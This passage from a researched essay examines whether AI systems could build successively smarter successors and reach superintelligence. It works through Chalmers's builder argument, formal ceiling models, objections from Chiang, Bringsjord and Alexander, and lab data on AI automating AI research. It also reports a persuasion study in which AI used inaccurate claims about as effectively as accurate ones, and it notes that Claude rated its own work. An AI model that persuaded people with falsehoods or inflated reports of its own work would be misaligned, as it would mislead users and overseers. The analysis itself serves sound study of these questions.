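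In October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), OpenAI claimed that agents using an unreleased model had solved at least 372 long-standing problems within weeks. On average, each solution took about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning by OpenAI's public models. Only 127 of the solutions came with code that guarantees their logical consistency, and mathematicians may need years to assess the rest. The 372 are about 9 per cent of the 4,000 problems OpenAI set its agents, and it hasn't published which ones they failed.

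If many of these results hold up, more can be achieved in mathematics than people have achieved so far. A machine that finds in hours proofs that experts hadn't found in decades is well ahead of them in practice, though the results don't show that people could never have found the same proofs.

### Persuasion

Persuasion has no correct answers to score against, and its difficulty depends on other minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the human persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to an AI system or a human persuader, without revealing which. A control group chatted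 with an AI about something non-political.

The human persuaders included the winners of an online persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours on average, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The table shows how many points each group moved opinion compared with the control.

| Persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement |
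|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |

The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points. The coached debaters had practised against the AI and had seen what it would have written in their place, but it still beat them by 4.1 points. No individual human clearly did better than the AI average. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers.

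Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short replies at a human pace, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Across the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed opinions more, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones.

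The experiments therefore support the idea that speed alone can take a system past the best humans, but they provide little evidence of better reasoning. The AI's effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again after 5 to 10 months. All the conversations were in text and between strangers, so a trusted friend or a good speaker might do better. A lead of a few points doesn't show how much more persuasive a machine could become.

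### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that a mind can't become arbitrarily intelligent on its own, because its environment limits it. A clever person who grew up alone in the jungle would achieve little. People with exceptionally high IQs don't have proportionally exceptional power over the world, and Chollet concluded that their surroundings limit them more than their brains do. He thought a superhuman brain in a human body would probably do no better in today's world than a smart person does.

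He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method of solving problems beats chance when one averages over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that this average includes worlds without any patterns, and that we don't live in one. He used the example of predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, a rule devised in the eighteenth century puts the probability of another head at

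(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule puts the chance of heads at about two thirds. It can learn any fixed bias, so it is more general than always guessing 73 per cent. But it can't detect that heads and tails are alternating, which a person quickly sees. Solomonoff's ideal predictor is more general than a person. In a world with patterns, some minds are therefore more general than others, and people are not at the top. But since no computer can run that predictor, the example doesn't show how far above people a machine could get.

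Yudkowsky replies that the argument from the environment would also rule out things that have happened. Chimpanzees depend on their environment too, but that didn't stop humans from becoming much more capable than chimpanzees. Human Go players had centuries of accumulated knowledge, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed them without using any of their games. In the MIRI reply, he accepts that a mind can't outrun light or use more matter than there is. But he denies that a bounded mind must therefore be harmless, since a supernova has a finite temperature and would still kill anyone near it.

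Chollet is right that an environment limits what intelligence can achieve, and Yudkowsky is right that this doesn't put the limit near the human level. The limit depends on the work. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games quickly because it knew the rules and needed only a computer, but a chemist has to wait for reactions. If experiments that nobody can speed up take 10 per cent of a project's time, and a machine does the rest a thousand times faster, the whole project goes only about ten times faster. If the experiments take just 2 per cent, it goes about 48 times faster.

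Yudkowsky made a similar allowance. He guessed that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster, but couldn't run new physics or biology experiments, might make progress only 50 times faster. At that rate, a century of research would still take them two years. A more intelligent researcher might also need fewer experiments, but nobody knows how many fewer.

### From separate tasks to superintelligence

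When a machine beats the best people at a task, it proves that better-than-human performance at that task is physically possible. A machine's failure at a task doesn't prove that people have reached the limit, because a later machine may succeed.

But the records belong to different machines. KataGo can't argue about public policy, and a language model that can do so may be weaker at Go. Even among general models, Epoch AI's *AI in math* puts Astra first in mathematics but behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Combining the machines would solve part of this problem. A computer that sends Go positions to one program and chess positions to another beats people at both games. There is no physical reason it couldn't have thousands of such programs.

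A collection like this could still fall short of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Someone running a company or starting a new science has to decide which problem to work on before any specialised program can help. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that excellent performance at one type of task doesn't justify assuming broad abilities beyond it. Researchers also choose tasks they can score, which are easier for machines to practise, so success at them is weaker evidence about judgement in situations nobody can score.

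The clearest cases of machines far surpassing people are still games like chess and Go. For tasks with no fixed rules, the argument for a large gap rests mostly on speed. If circuits can do what a brain does, physics appears to allow them to do it thousands of times faster, and a mind that fast would be far ahead of people wherever more time to think helps. This argument assumes that the brain is a machine whose work other machines could do, which is also the starting point of Chalmers's argument from emulation. It doesn't require a higher kind of intelligence or a complete ranking of minds.

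## Whether each machine can build a better one

A machine can be physically possible even if nobody can ever build it. Physics might allow a machine a thousand times as intelligent as any person, while people might be able to build only machines slightly more intelligent than themselves, and each of those machines only ones slightly more intelligent than itself. To get from a possible superintelligence to an actual one, the builder argument needs a series of machines in which people can build the first, each machine can build the next, and the last is superintelligent.

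### The design ceiling

Suppose for now that intelligence has a scale on which the most intelligent human being scores 100. The design ceiling, d(x), is the intelligence of the best system that a designer of intelligence x is able to build. It is the same function as Chalmers's G′, applied to intelligence. If d(100) is 150, the best machine that people can build scores 150. The argument starts from two assumptions:

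- Rising ceiling: a more intelligent designer has a strictly higher ceiling. If y > x, then d(y) > d(x).
- Takeoff: people can build something more intelligent than themselves. In symbols, d(100) > 100.

It follows that every machine in the series can build one more intelligent than itself. If a designer of intelligence x builds a machine of higher intelligence y, then y is at most d(x). Because the machine is more intelligent than its designer, the limit on what it can build, d(y), is higher than d(x). Therefore d(y) > d(x) ≥ y, so the machine can build something more intelligent than itself. By the takeoff assumption, people can build a first machine that is more intelligent than they are. If that machine builds a better one, the same reasoning applies to the new machine, and so on.

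The proof requires every designer to be able to build a machine strictly more intelligent than itself. No machine has to be the best its designer could have built. Suppose that every designer with an intelligence of 100 or above can build machines up to a level of exactly 150. People could then build a machine at 150, but that machine could not build one more intelligent than itself.

### Two series with the same first step

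The proof uses only the order of intelligences, so it can't show how far the series goes. Two possible rules for the ceiling, d(x) = 100 + x/2 and d(x) = 1.5x, both satisfy the two assumptions. If each designer builds the best machine it can, the rules give these results:

| Generation | Fading series, d(x) = 100 + x/2 | Steady series, d(x) = 1.5x |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 150 | 150 |
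| 2 | 175 | 225 |
| 3 | 187.5 | 337.5 |
| 6 | 198.4 | 1,139 |
| 12 | 199.98 | 12,975 |

In the fading series, the distance to 200 halves with each generation, so no machine reaches it. The steady series eventually passes any number. If superintelligence begins at 10,000, a hundred times the human level, the steady series reaches it in 12 generations and the fading series never does, even though every machine in both can build a better one. The two assumptions therefore don't imply superintelligence. The first machine scores 150 under both rules, so seeing people build it wouldn't show which rule holds.

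Under the fading rule, a level can also be possible but out of reach. A machine at 300 would have a ceiling of 250, so it could build machines better than any in the series, but no machine in the series could build a machine at 300.

Chalmers defines his series so that each machine surpasses its maker by at least δ, the first machine's lead over its creator. A long enough series would therefore reach superintelligence, but the definition makes it harder to defend the claim that the series continues. In the fading series, δ is 50. The first machine can build one at 175, which is only 25 higher, so the new machine doesn't count as the next member of Chalmers's series.

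A series with a limit can still go very far if the limit is high. If d(x) = 100 + 0.99x, for example, the limit is 10,000, and the series passes 5,000 in 68 generations.

### When the number of levels is finite

If there are only finitely many levels of intelligence, the two assumptions contradict each other. Suppose there are five levels and people are at level 3. By the takeoff assumption, they can build a machine at level 4 or 5. The proof implies that a machine at level 4 could build one at level 5, which could build one at level 6, but there is no level 6. The same contradiction arises with a million levels, but after more steps.

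A fixed amount of matter and energy can store only a finite amount of information, so it allows only finitely many different machines. If physics limits how much matter and energy designers can ever use, at least one assumption is false. If people can build something more intelligent than themselves, the false assumption is that a more intelligent designer can always build something better than a less intelligent one could. This stops being true at the highest level of intelligence, if not before.

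The contradiction requires a finite number of levels, not just a top level. If every number up to and including 200 were a possible level, the fading rule would satisfy both assumptions. A machine at 200 could build only its equal, but the series would never reach 200.

The builder argument survives if the rising ceiling fails only far above the human level, because the series doesn't have to continue forever.

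### Extendible methods

The takeoff assumption rests mainly on Chalmers's idea of an extendible method, meaning one that people can easily improve. If people use such a method to make a machine as intelligent as themselves, they can then improve the method and make a better machine. This follows from the definition, so the assumption depends on whether the method used to make the first such machine will be extendible.

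Some methods of producing human-level intelligence aren't extendible, meaning they can't easily be improved to produce greater intelligence. Chalmers's example is biological reproduction, since getting better at it doesn't make the children more likely to be geniuses. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, but he thinks it could lead to a method that is, because emulated brains on fast hardware, or in large groups, might do the necessary research much sooner than people would. He expects machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible because people can improve the algorithms, and direct programming because almost every program written so far could be improved.

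According to *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017), the AI researcher Toby Walsh objects that this confuses the ability to do a task with the ability to improve at it. Playing better chess doesn't make a program better at writing chess programs. Walsh's example is Chalmers's remark that people will be able to improve a learning algorithm soon after it produces AI. But that remark is about improvements made by people, who have often improved learning algorithms before. Walsh's distinction is a stronger objection to the rising-ceiling assumption, because from the second generation on the machines themselves have to be good designers.

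McDermott argued that no method is extendible without limits. In his formal version, each improved program must solve every problem in a certain class in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows with problem size n like n² or n³ rather than 2ⁿ. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. If they are right, no method meets McDermott's condition. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) replied that an intelligence explosion requires only a program that improves until it vastly outperforms people. Chess programs already outperform people without solving chess. Chalmers answered that he uses extendibility only to get from AI to AI+, so a small, finite amount is enough. He expects more intelligent systems to find new methods.

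An opponent could still deny takeoff by claiming that people are at a local maximum, a design that no small change would improve. But designers aren't limited to small changes, and Chalmers thinks that intelligence can vary in so many ways that some route to greater intelligence probably exists. These points make it plausible that people can build something more intelligent than themselves, but they don't prove it.

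### The proportionality thesis

To rule out the fading series, Chalmers relies on the proportionality thesis. In terms of the ceiling, it holds that whenever y > x,

d(y)/d(x) ≥ y/x.

A designer who is 50 per cent more intelligent must therefore have a ceiling at least 50 per cent higher. The fading series fails this test at the first step, where intelligence rises by 50 per cent, from 100 to 150, but the ceiling rises by only about 17 per cent, from 150 to 175. In the steady series, the ceiling rises by exactly 50 per cent, from 150 to 225.

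Rearranging the formula gives d(y)/y ≥ d(x)/x, so the ratio of the highest intelligence a designer can build to its own intelligence never falls as intelligence rises. Takeoff means this ratio is above 1 for people. If it is 1.1, every later machine can build one at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, so the gains can't shrink towards zero.

The thesis isn't enough without takeoff. If a system of intelligence x creates one of intelligence d(x), the rule d(x) = 0.9x satisfies the thesis, but every creation is 10 per cent less intelligent than its creator.

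Chalmers gives an example of how the thesis could fail. A 10 per cent increase in intelligence might lead to only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The table compares this with steady gains and with gains that shrink more slowly.

| Gain in each generation | After 3 generations | After 25 generations | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, ... | 118 | 121 | About 121 |
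| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, ... | 119 | 145 | None |
| 10% every time | 133 | 1,083 | None |

If the gains halve each generation, the level never rises more than about 21 per cent above the start, while steady gains of 10 per cent increase it tenfold in 25 generations. In the middle row, where the gain in generation n is 10/n per cent, the level rises without limit because the percentages add up to an infinite total. But doubling the starting level takes more than 600 generations, and multiplying it by a hundred takes about 6 × 10¹⁹, so this growth supports the builder argument no better than growth with a limit would.

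In his 2012 reply, Chalmers states the thesis in terms of differences. If one machine is δ more intelligent than another, its ceiling is at least δ higher. This also rules out the fading series, but the growth it guarantees is much slower. If people score 100 and can build a machine that scores 110, each later machine can build one at least 10 points above itself, and a hundredfold increase could take 990 generations. Under the ratio version, the same first gain of 10 per cent leads to a hundredfold increase within 49 generations. Chalmers's estimate of about a hundred generations therefore depends on which version is true.

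Both versions are stronger than the claim that better designers build better machines. Walsh accepts that a system might improve itself infinitely many times without ever passing some fixed limit. Yampolskiy expects early, easy improvements to be followed by rarer and smaller ones. Chalmers, however, finds the thesis plausible, partly because people who differ only a little in design ability, such as Turing and an average person, have differed enormously in what they designed.

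### Generations and years

The proportionality thesis concerns generations, so it doesn't show how long the series would take. If each generation takes two years, 49 generations take 98 years, which is longer than the "decades" Chalmers allows between AI+ and superintelligence. If each takes six months, they take 24.5 years.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines a common model in which capability grows continuously:

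Ȧ = kAʳ.

In the model Ȧ = kAʳ, A is an AI system's capability, Ȧ is its rate of growth, and k and r are constants. If r is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed of progress, and growth is exponential. If r is greater than 1, capability becomes infinite in a finite time, though Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. If r is one half, capability grows roughly with the square of time. So capability has no upper limit in this model even when doubling it less than doubles the speed of progress.

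A plateau requires another term in the equation. With r equal to 1, for example, subtracting kA²/K makes growth stop when A reaches K. If K is 10,000, this term slows growth by only 1 per cent when A is 100, but by half when A is 5,000. It would therefore be hard to estimate the limit from early progress.

"Diminishing returns" can mean that progress slows, fails to speed up, or approaches a limit, and only some of these outcomes prevent superintelligence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which ideas get harder to find, and progress keeps accelerating only if the returns exceed a threshold. Progress could still continue for a long time below that threshold.

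Ord also points out that if each generation takes a fixed time, growth can't reach infinity by a finite date, however large the improvements. The builder argument doesn't depend on reaching infinity, because superintelligence needs only a finite increase. But if each generation has to train a large model or build a factory, its successors may arrive later than we would expect from their intelligence alone.

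### From "can build" to "will build"

Even if every machine can build a sufficiently better one, the series could stop if one of them doesn't. Chalmers's phrase "absent defeaters" covers this possibility at every generation. If each of 49 generations had a 95 per cent chance of producing the next, the series would have about an 8 per cent chance of finishing. At 99 per cent per generation, the chance would be about 61 per cent.

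These figures apply to a single line of machines with no second attempts. If one laboratory or machine declined to continue, another might carry on, which would raise the overall chance. Chalmers considers the suggestion that a single AI+ that greatly values creating better ones would be enough. He thinks this may be true of the first AI+, but existing machines might be able to stop a later one.

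### Teachers, IQs and compilers

Chalmers wrote a parody of Good's argument after a teacher at one of his talks suggested that his reasoning might also apply to teaching. In the parody, a "superteacher" surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities, including teaching teachers. Superteachers could therefore teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The reasoning has the same form as the proof about design ceilings, but few people would expect such an explosion.

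Chalmers suggests that it may be impossible to teach a superteacher, and that the limits of the human brain may cause diminishing returns. A defender of the builder argument can reply that a designer can give a machine more memory or a different architecture, whereas a teacher must work with the pupil's existing brain.

Ted Chiang's New Yorker essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021) responds to the fear that programs will endlessly design better versions of themselves, according to Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. Chiang questions the assumption that someone with an IQ of 300 could work out how to raise another person's IQ from 300 to 350. Perhaps they could raise other people's IQs only to 200.

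If we treat these numbers as levels on the scale used above, then d(300) = 200, which is consistent with both the rising ceiling and takeoff. Under the rule d(x) = 100 + x/3, people at level 100 can build a machine at 133, which can build one at 144, which can build one at 148, and so on toward a limit of 150. Someone at 300 would have a ceiling of 200, but nothing in the series could produce that person, who would have to arise some other way, perhaps by an extraordinary accident of birth.

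Chiang's example conflicts with the proportionality thesis. If people at 100 can build something above 100, the thesis implies that someone at 300 can build something above 300. Since the example is coherent, a defender of the builder argument needs evidence that intelligence doesn't work as the example describes.

*Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, an online reply to Chiang, suggests taking smaller steps. A person with an IQ of 300 might not be able to produce someone at 350, but could perhaps produce someone at 301, and fifty such steps would reach 350. This works only if the steps stay the same size. If each is half as large as the one before, the series goes 301, 301.5, 301.75 and never reaches 302. A smaller first step is easier to believe in, but it doesn't make the later steps any more likely.

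Chiang also compares self-improvement to a compiler that compiles itself. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a computer can run. Suppose programmers write the source code for a new compiler that produces fast programs, and translate it with an old compiler that produces slow ones. The new compiler then produces fast programs but runs slowly itself. When the programmers use it to translate its own source code, they get a version that also runs fast.

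Repeating the process changes nothing. The slow and fast versions follow the same source code, so they produce the same output, and the fast version can only reproduce itself. The rising-ceiling assumption can fail in this way because one version can run much faster than the other and still have the same ceiling.

The comparison is limited because a compiler never writes better source code for itself. An AI that could do that would be more like the programmers. But the example shows that a system can improve in one respect without becoming a better designer.

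In another example, Chiang imagines a program as capable as an average human programmer that runs a hundred times faster for a year. He compares this to locking a person in a room for a hundred years with a single programming task. According to the online reply, people can't attach a second brain to their own, but an AI can use more computing power, and researchers can improve a network this way without understanding how it works. Adding computing power would then be an extendible method, but it would support the proportionality thesis only if more intelligent systems were correspondingly better at obtaining or using that power.

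### Classes of computing machine

The philosopher and computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord argues in *Belief in the Singularity is Logically Brittle* (2012) that machines can't reach superintelligence by building better machines. In Chalmers's summary, the argument ranks machines by what they can compute. Ordinary computers belong to a class Bringsjord calls M2, which contains everything equivalent to a Turing machine. Machines in the higher class M3 could solve problems that no Turing machine can, such as working out, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. Bringsjord's main argument is that M2 machines can never create M3 machines, so ordinary AI can never lead to superintelligence.

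The claim about creation is correct if a machine can create only programs. An M2 machine can run any program it writes, so it can compute whatever that program computes. It therefore cannot reach M3 by writing programs.

Chalmers replies that intelligence doesn't depend on this class alone. If ordinary people are in M2, then so are mice, apes and Einstein, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that people are near the top of it. A machine could therefore be far more intelligent than Einstein without leaving M2. A series of better machines soon runs out of levels in Bringsjord's ranking because the ranking has only a few. Chalmers's reply defeats Bringsjord's main argument unless superintelligence requires solving problems that no Turing machine can solve, which Chalmers's definition doesn't require.

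Chalmers also questions the claim about creation itself. An AI could control physical equipment as well as write programs. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can compute, an M2 machine might assemble an M3 machine out of them, because a robot that follows a simple program can build something whose behaviour the program could never calculate.

Bringsjord also argues that people are already in M3 while AI must stay in M2, so AI can't even reach the human level. Chalmers sees little reason to put people in M3, and rejects the arguments from Gödel's theorem that Bringsjord has used elsewhere. If people were in M3, their brains would presumably depend on natural processes that go beyond ordinary computation, and Chalmers sees no obvious reason why engineers couldn't use the same processes.

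### When a creator ranks above its creation

*AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander 2020) challenges the takeoff assumption more directly. It proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that creates another without help must rank above it. The Knight-Darwin Law is the biological principle that no line of organisms can continue forever with only one parent in each generation.

Alexander ranks agents with ordinals, which continue past the whole numbers to ω, the first infinite ordinal, then ω + 1, and so on. He uses certain programs to represent ordinals. A program that stops without printing anything represents 0. One that prints only a program for 0 represents 1, one that prints only a program for 1 represents 2, and one that prints programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on without end represents ω. In general, each program represents the smallest ordinal greater than all those represented by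 the programs it prints.

This measure is based on the programs that an agent knows to be names of ordinals. The agent's intelligence is the smallest ordinal greater than all the ordinals those programs name, so an agent ranks higher if it can recognise names for larger ordinals. Alexander argues that this takes creativity and the ability to generalise, because naming a much larger ordinal requires a new idea. He doesn't claim that this is the one true measure of intelligence.

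Suppose an agent X creates an agent Y, knows Y's code, and knows that Y is truthful, meaning that everything Y knows is true. The proof has four steps.

1. Imagine telling Y to list forever all the names for ordinals that it knows.
2. X knows Y's code, so X can write a program P that prints exactly this list.
3. X knows that Y is truthful, so X knows that everything P prints is a name. Therefore X knows that P is a name too.
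4. P names the smallest ordinal greater than everything on Y's list, which is Y's intelligence. X knows that P is a name, so X's intelligence is greater than Y's.

The creator X doesn't have to run Y, the machine it builds, so the proof works even if Y is too fast or too complicated for X to simulate. On this measure, a creator that meets the conditions can only build machines that rank below itself. Each machine in a line of such creators therefore has a smaller ordinal than the one before it, and because a descending series of ordinals can't continue forever, the line must eventually end.

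*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), an earlier paper by Alexander, concludes that an intelligence explosion may still be possible but is "not a foregone conclusion". The theorem's conditions are very strong. Both agents must be truthful and know every logical consequence of what they know, and no real AI system comes close to meeting either condition. The creator must also know that its creation is truthful, which requires far more than good test results.

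The theorem applies only if the agent knows that its creation is truthful. It doesn't prevent an agent from creating something more intelligent that it can't fully vouch for, and engineers often release software without that assurance. It also doesn't prevent an agent that knows its own code from printing an exact copy of itself, which has the same intelligence by any measure. The agent can't know that the copy is truthful, because it would then know the same about itself, and a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that an idealised truthful agent can't know both its own code and its own truthfulness.

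Collaboration is another way around the theorem. Two agents could each write part of Y and keep their parts secret from each other. If they trust each other, both can trust Y, but neither knows all its code, so Y may rank above both. Alexander adds that if a single agent created both collaborators and could work out Y's code and truthfulness from theirs, Y must still rank below that agent.

The measure also leaves out most of what people would want from a superintelligence. Alexander accepts that Y may be faster than X and better at solving practical problems, even as mathematical knowledge declines from one generation to the next. The decline could also take many generations. An agent at ω can create one at a million, which can create one at 999,999, and so on for a million generations, while Chalmers's argument needs only about a hundred.

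## What is known about AI systems improving AI systems

A series of self-improving machines could reach superintelligence or level off first, depending on how design skill grows with intelligence. This is an empirical question, and for decades the only evidence came from the history of computing and other technologies. Since early 2025, AI companies have used AI agents to help build new AI systems, and some have published measurements of the results.

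### Turing and the average person

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designed nothing of importance. He considers the difference in their design skill small, so he expects a machine that is 10 per cent more capable to improve the next generation by significantly more than 10 per cent.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing. Nobody had yet made the easy discoveries, so a good designer could make large improvements. A sceptic can accept that small differences in skill had large effects in Turing's time and still deny that they would have large effects after dozens of generations of machines.

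Thorstad also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design skill. He argues that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. If Chalmers restated the example purely in terms of design skill, the thesis would require Turing's computers to be good designers, and it isn't clear that they could design anything. It also isn't clear why Turing's lead over an average person should count as small, since his designs are good evidence that it was large.

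These objections undermine the example, but they don't show that the thesis is false. Thorstad doubts it mainly because research usually gets harder. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. After adjusting for inflation, American regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. From 1971 to 1991, developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Thorstad expects machines to face the same problem in AI research, because even a better researcher has to work on the harder problems that remain.

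### Bostrom's equation

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes the speed of self-improvement with an equation:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. A more intelligent machine can contribute more effort, so the outcome depends on how recalcitrance changes as intelligence rises. The table is based on the assumptions that effort is proportional to intelligence and that the first doubling of intelligence takes a year.

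| When intelligence doubles, recalcitrance ... | Time to reach 100 times the starting level |
|---|---|
| halves | 1.98 years |
| stays the same | 6.6 years |
| doubles | 99 years |
| quadruples | 3,333 years |

None of these cases has an upper limit, but rising recalcitrance can slow the series so much that this hardly matters.

Intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time only if recalcitrance falls, as in the top row. Bostrom assumes that it falls. In his example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures fit a model in which people's effort stays constant and the machine adds its own, which starts equal to theirs and grows with its intelligence.

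Bostrom justifies the assumption by citing Moore's law, the observation that the capacity of computer hardware doubles about every two years. He also allows for better software, and supposes that a roughly constant effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months. The same effort would then add one unit of capacity in the first 18 months, two in the next 18 and four in the 18 after that, so each unit would take half as much effort as in the previous period.

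Thorstad replies that the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant. He cites a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the capacity of chips took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. He also denies that intelligence has kept pace with hardware. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance.

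The eighteenfold rise in effort is weaker evidence on its own than it looks. If transistor counts doubled every two years, they rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. By 2014, 18 times the effort was adding about three million times as many transistors a year, so the effort per added transistor had fallen by a factor of more than 100,000. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, Bostrom's equation would still produce an explosion. But if each doubling of transistors added one unit of intelligence, the effort needed per unit would have risen eighteenfold.

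Thorstad's objection therefore requires both that effort rises and that intelligence grows slowly relative to hardware. Results from chess and weather prediction support the second claim, but they depend on how people measure performance at those tasks. Ranking computers by intelligence can't show how fast intelligence grows, because both scales rank the computers the same way.

### What the laboratories have measured

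According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, almost all evidence on the automation of AI research comes from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. The results in this table are Anthropic's own.

| Measurement | What judged the result | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much faster Claude made some training code | A timer and correctness checks | About 3 times (May 2025) | About 52 times (April 2026) |
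| How often Claude chose a better next step than a researcher | Claude | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Claude | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |

Anthropic repeats the first test with every model it releases. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make that code run as fast as possible. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster. In under a year, the models' results went from slightly worse than what a researcher achieves in a working day to 13 times better.

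Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cautions in a footnote against reading the 52 as a speedup in real training, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. If code wastes 90 per cent of its running time, for example, removing the waste makes it 10 times faster, but this can be done only once. The comparison between models is more informative, since they all started from the same code. It measures skill at a piece of AI development directly, so it avoids the confusion between intelligence and design skill in the Turing example. But Anthropic had already chosen the goal and how to score it, which is often the harder part of research.

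Anthropic tested Claude models' judgement about what to do next, using 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed the models the work up to that point and asked what they would do. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged the model's suggestion against the researcher's choice. Picking moments where people had gone wrong favours the models. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

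The share of work that Claude leads comes from a much wider survey of tasks. According to the Chinese technology news outlet IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude studied how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. The ratings use Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale. Epoch AI had published a list of over sixty AI research tasks as a first attempt at a complete list.

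According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" a task at level 4, where it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, which includes close collaboration with people, but none was at level 5, where AI works without people. Claude supplied the ratings, so any bias in how it judges its own work would affect the result.

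It is also hard to infer a rate of progress from a share of tasks. Suppose the tasks that Claude leads used to take up 26 per cent of the total time, and that it now finishes them instantly. If everything else took as long as before, the whole process would be only about 1.35 times faster.

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey, from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and found that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the sample size, how Anthropic framed the survey, and earlier findings that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

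OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that people can give clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An AI classifier judged which tasks OpenAI's agents had completed successfully. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

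By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agents' time for every day of human work. Its researchers were running more experiments than at any time since its records began in January 2025, but they also had more computing power, so the agents may not account for all of the increase. High-level planning made up a very small fraction of what the agents wrote, and people still set the research priorities.

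### Research without human direction

In the builder argument, machines eventually have to design their successors themselves, including deciding what to try. Anthropic tested part of this in a project on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was 0 per cent if the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 per cent if it did as well as it had when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97 per cent after a total of 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing.

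The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The study shows that agents can search for a good method when they have a reliable score to improve. Designers of new AI systems often lack such a score, because testing an idea may require an expensive training run.

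Outside researchers have reached mixed conclusions. In a 2025 study, Si and colleagues found that AI-generated ideas for AI research were rated highly compared with human ones. In 2026, Trehan and Chopra examined four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses both in choosing what to do and in carrying it out. The two findings are compatible, because high ratings for an idea don't show that it works.

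Anthropic argues that AI can speed up progress even without good judgement about which problems matter. Most advances come from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, while ideas as important as the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, arrive years apart. This is a good reason to expect faster progress with existing approaches. But if those approaches have a limit, getting past it might take the kind of idea that machines haven't yet been shown to produce.

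### Whether the feedback sustains itself

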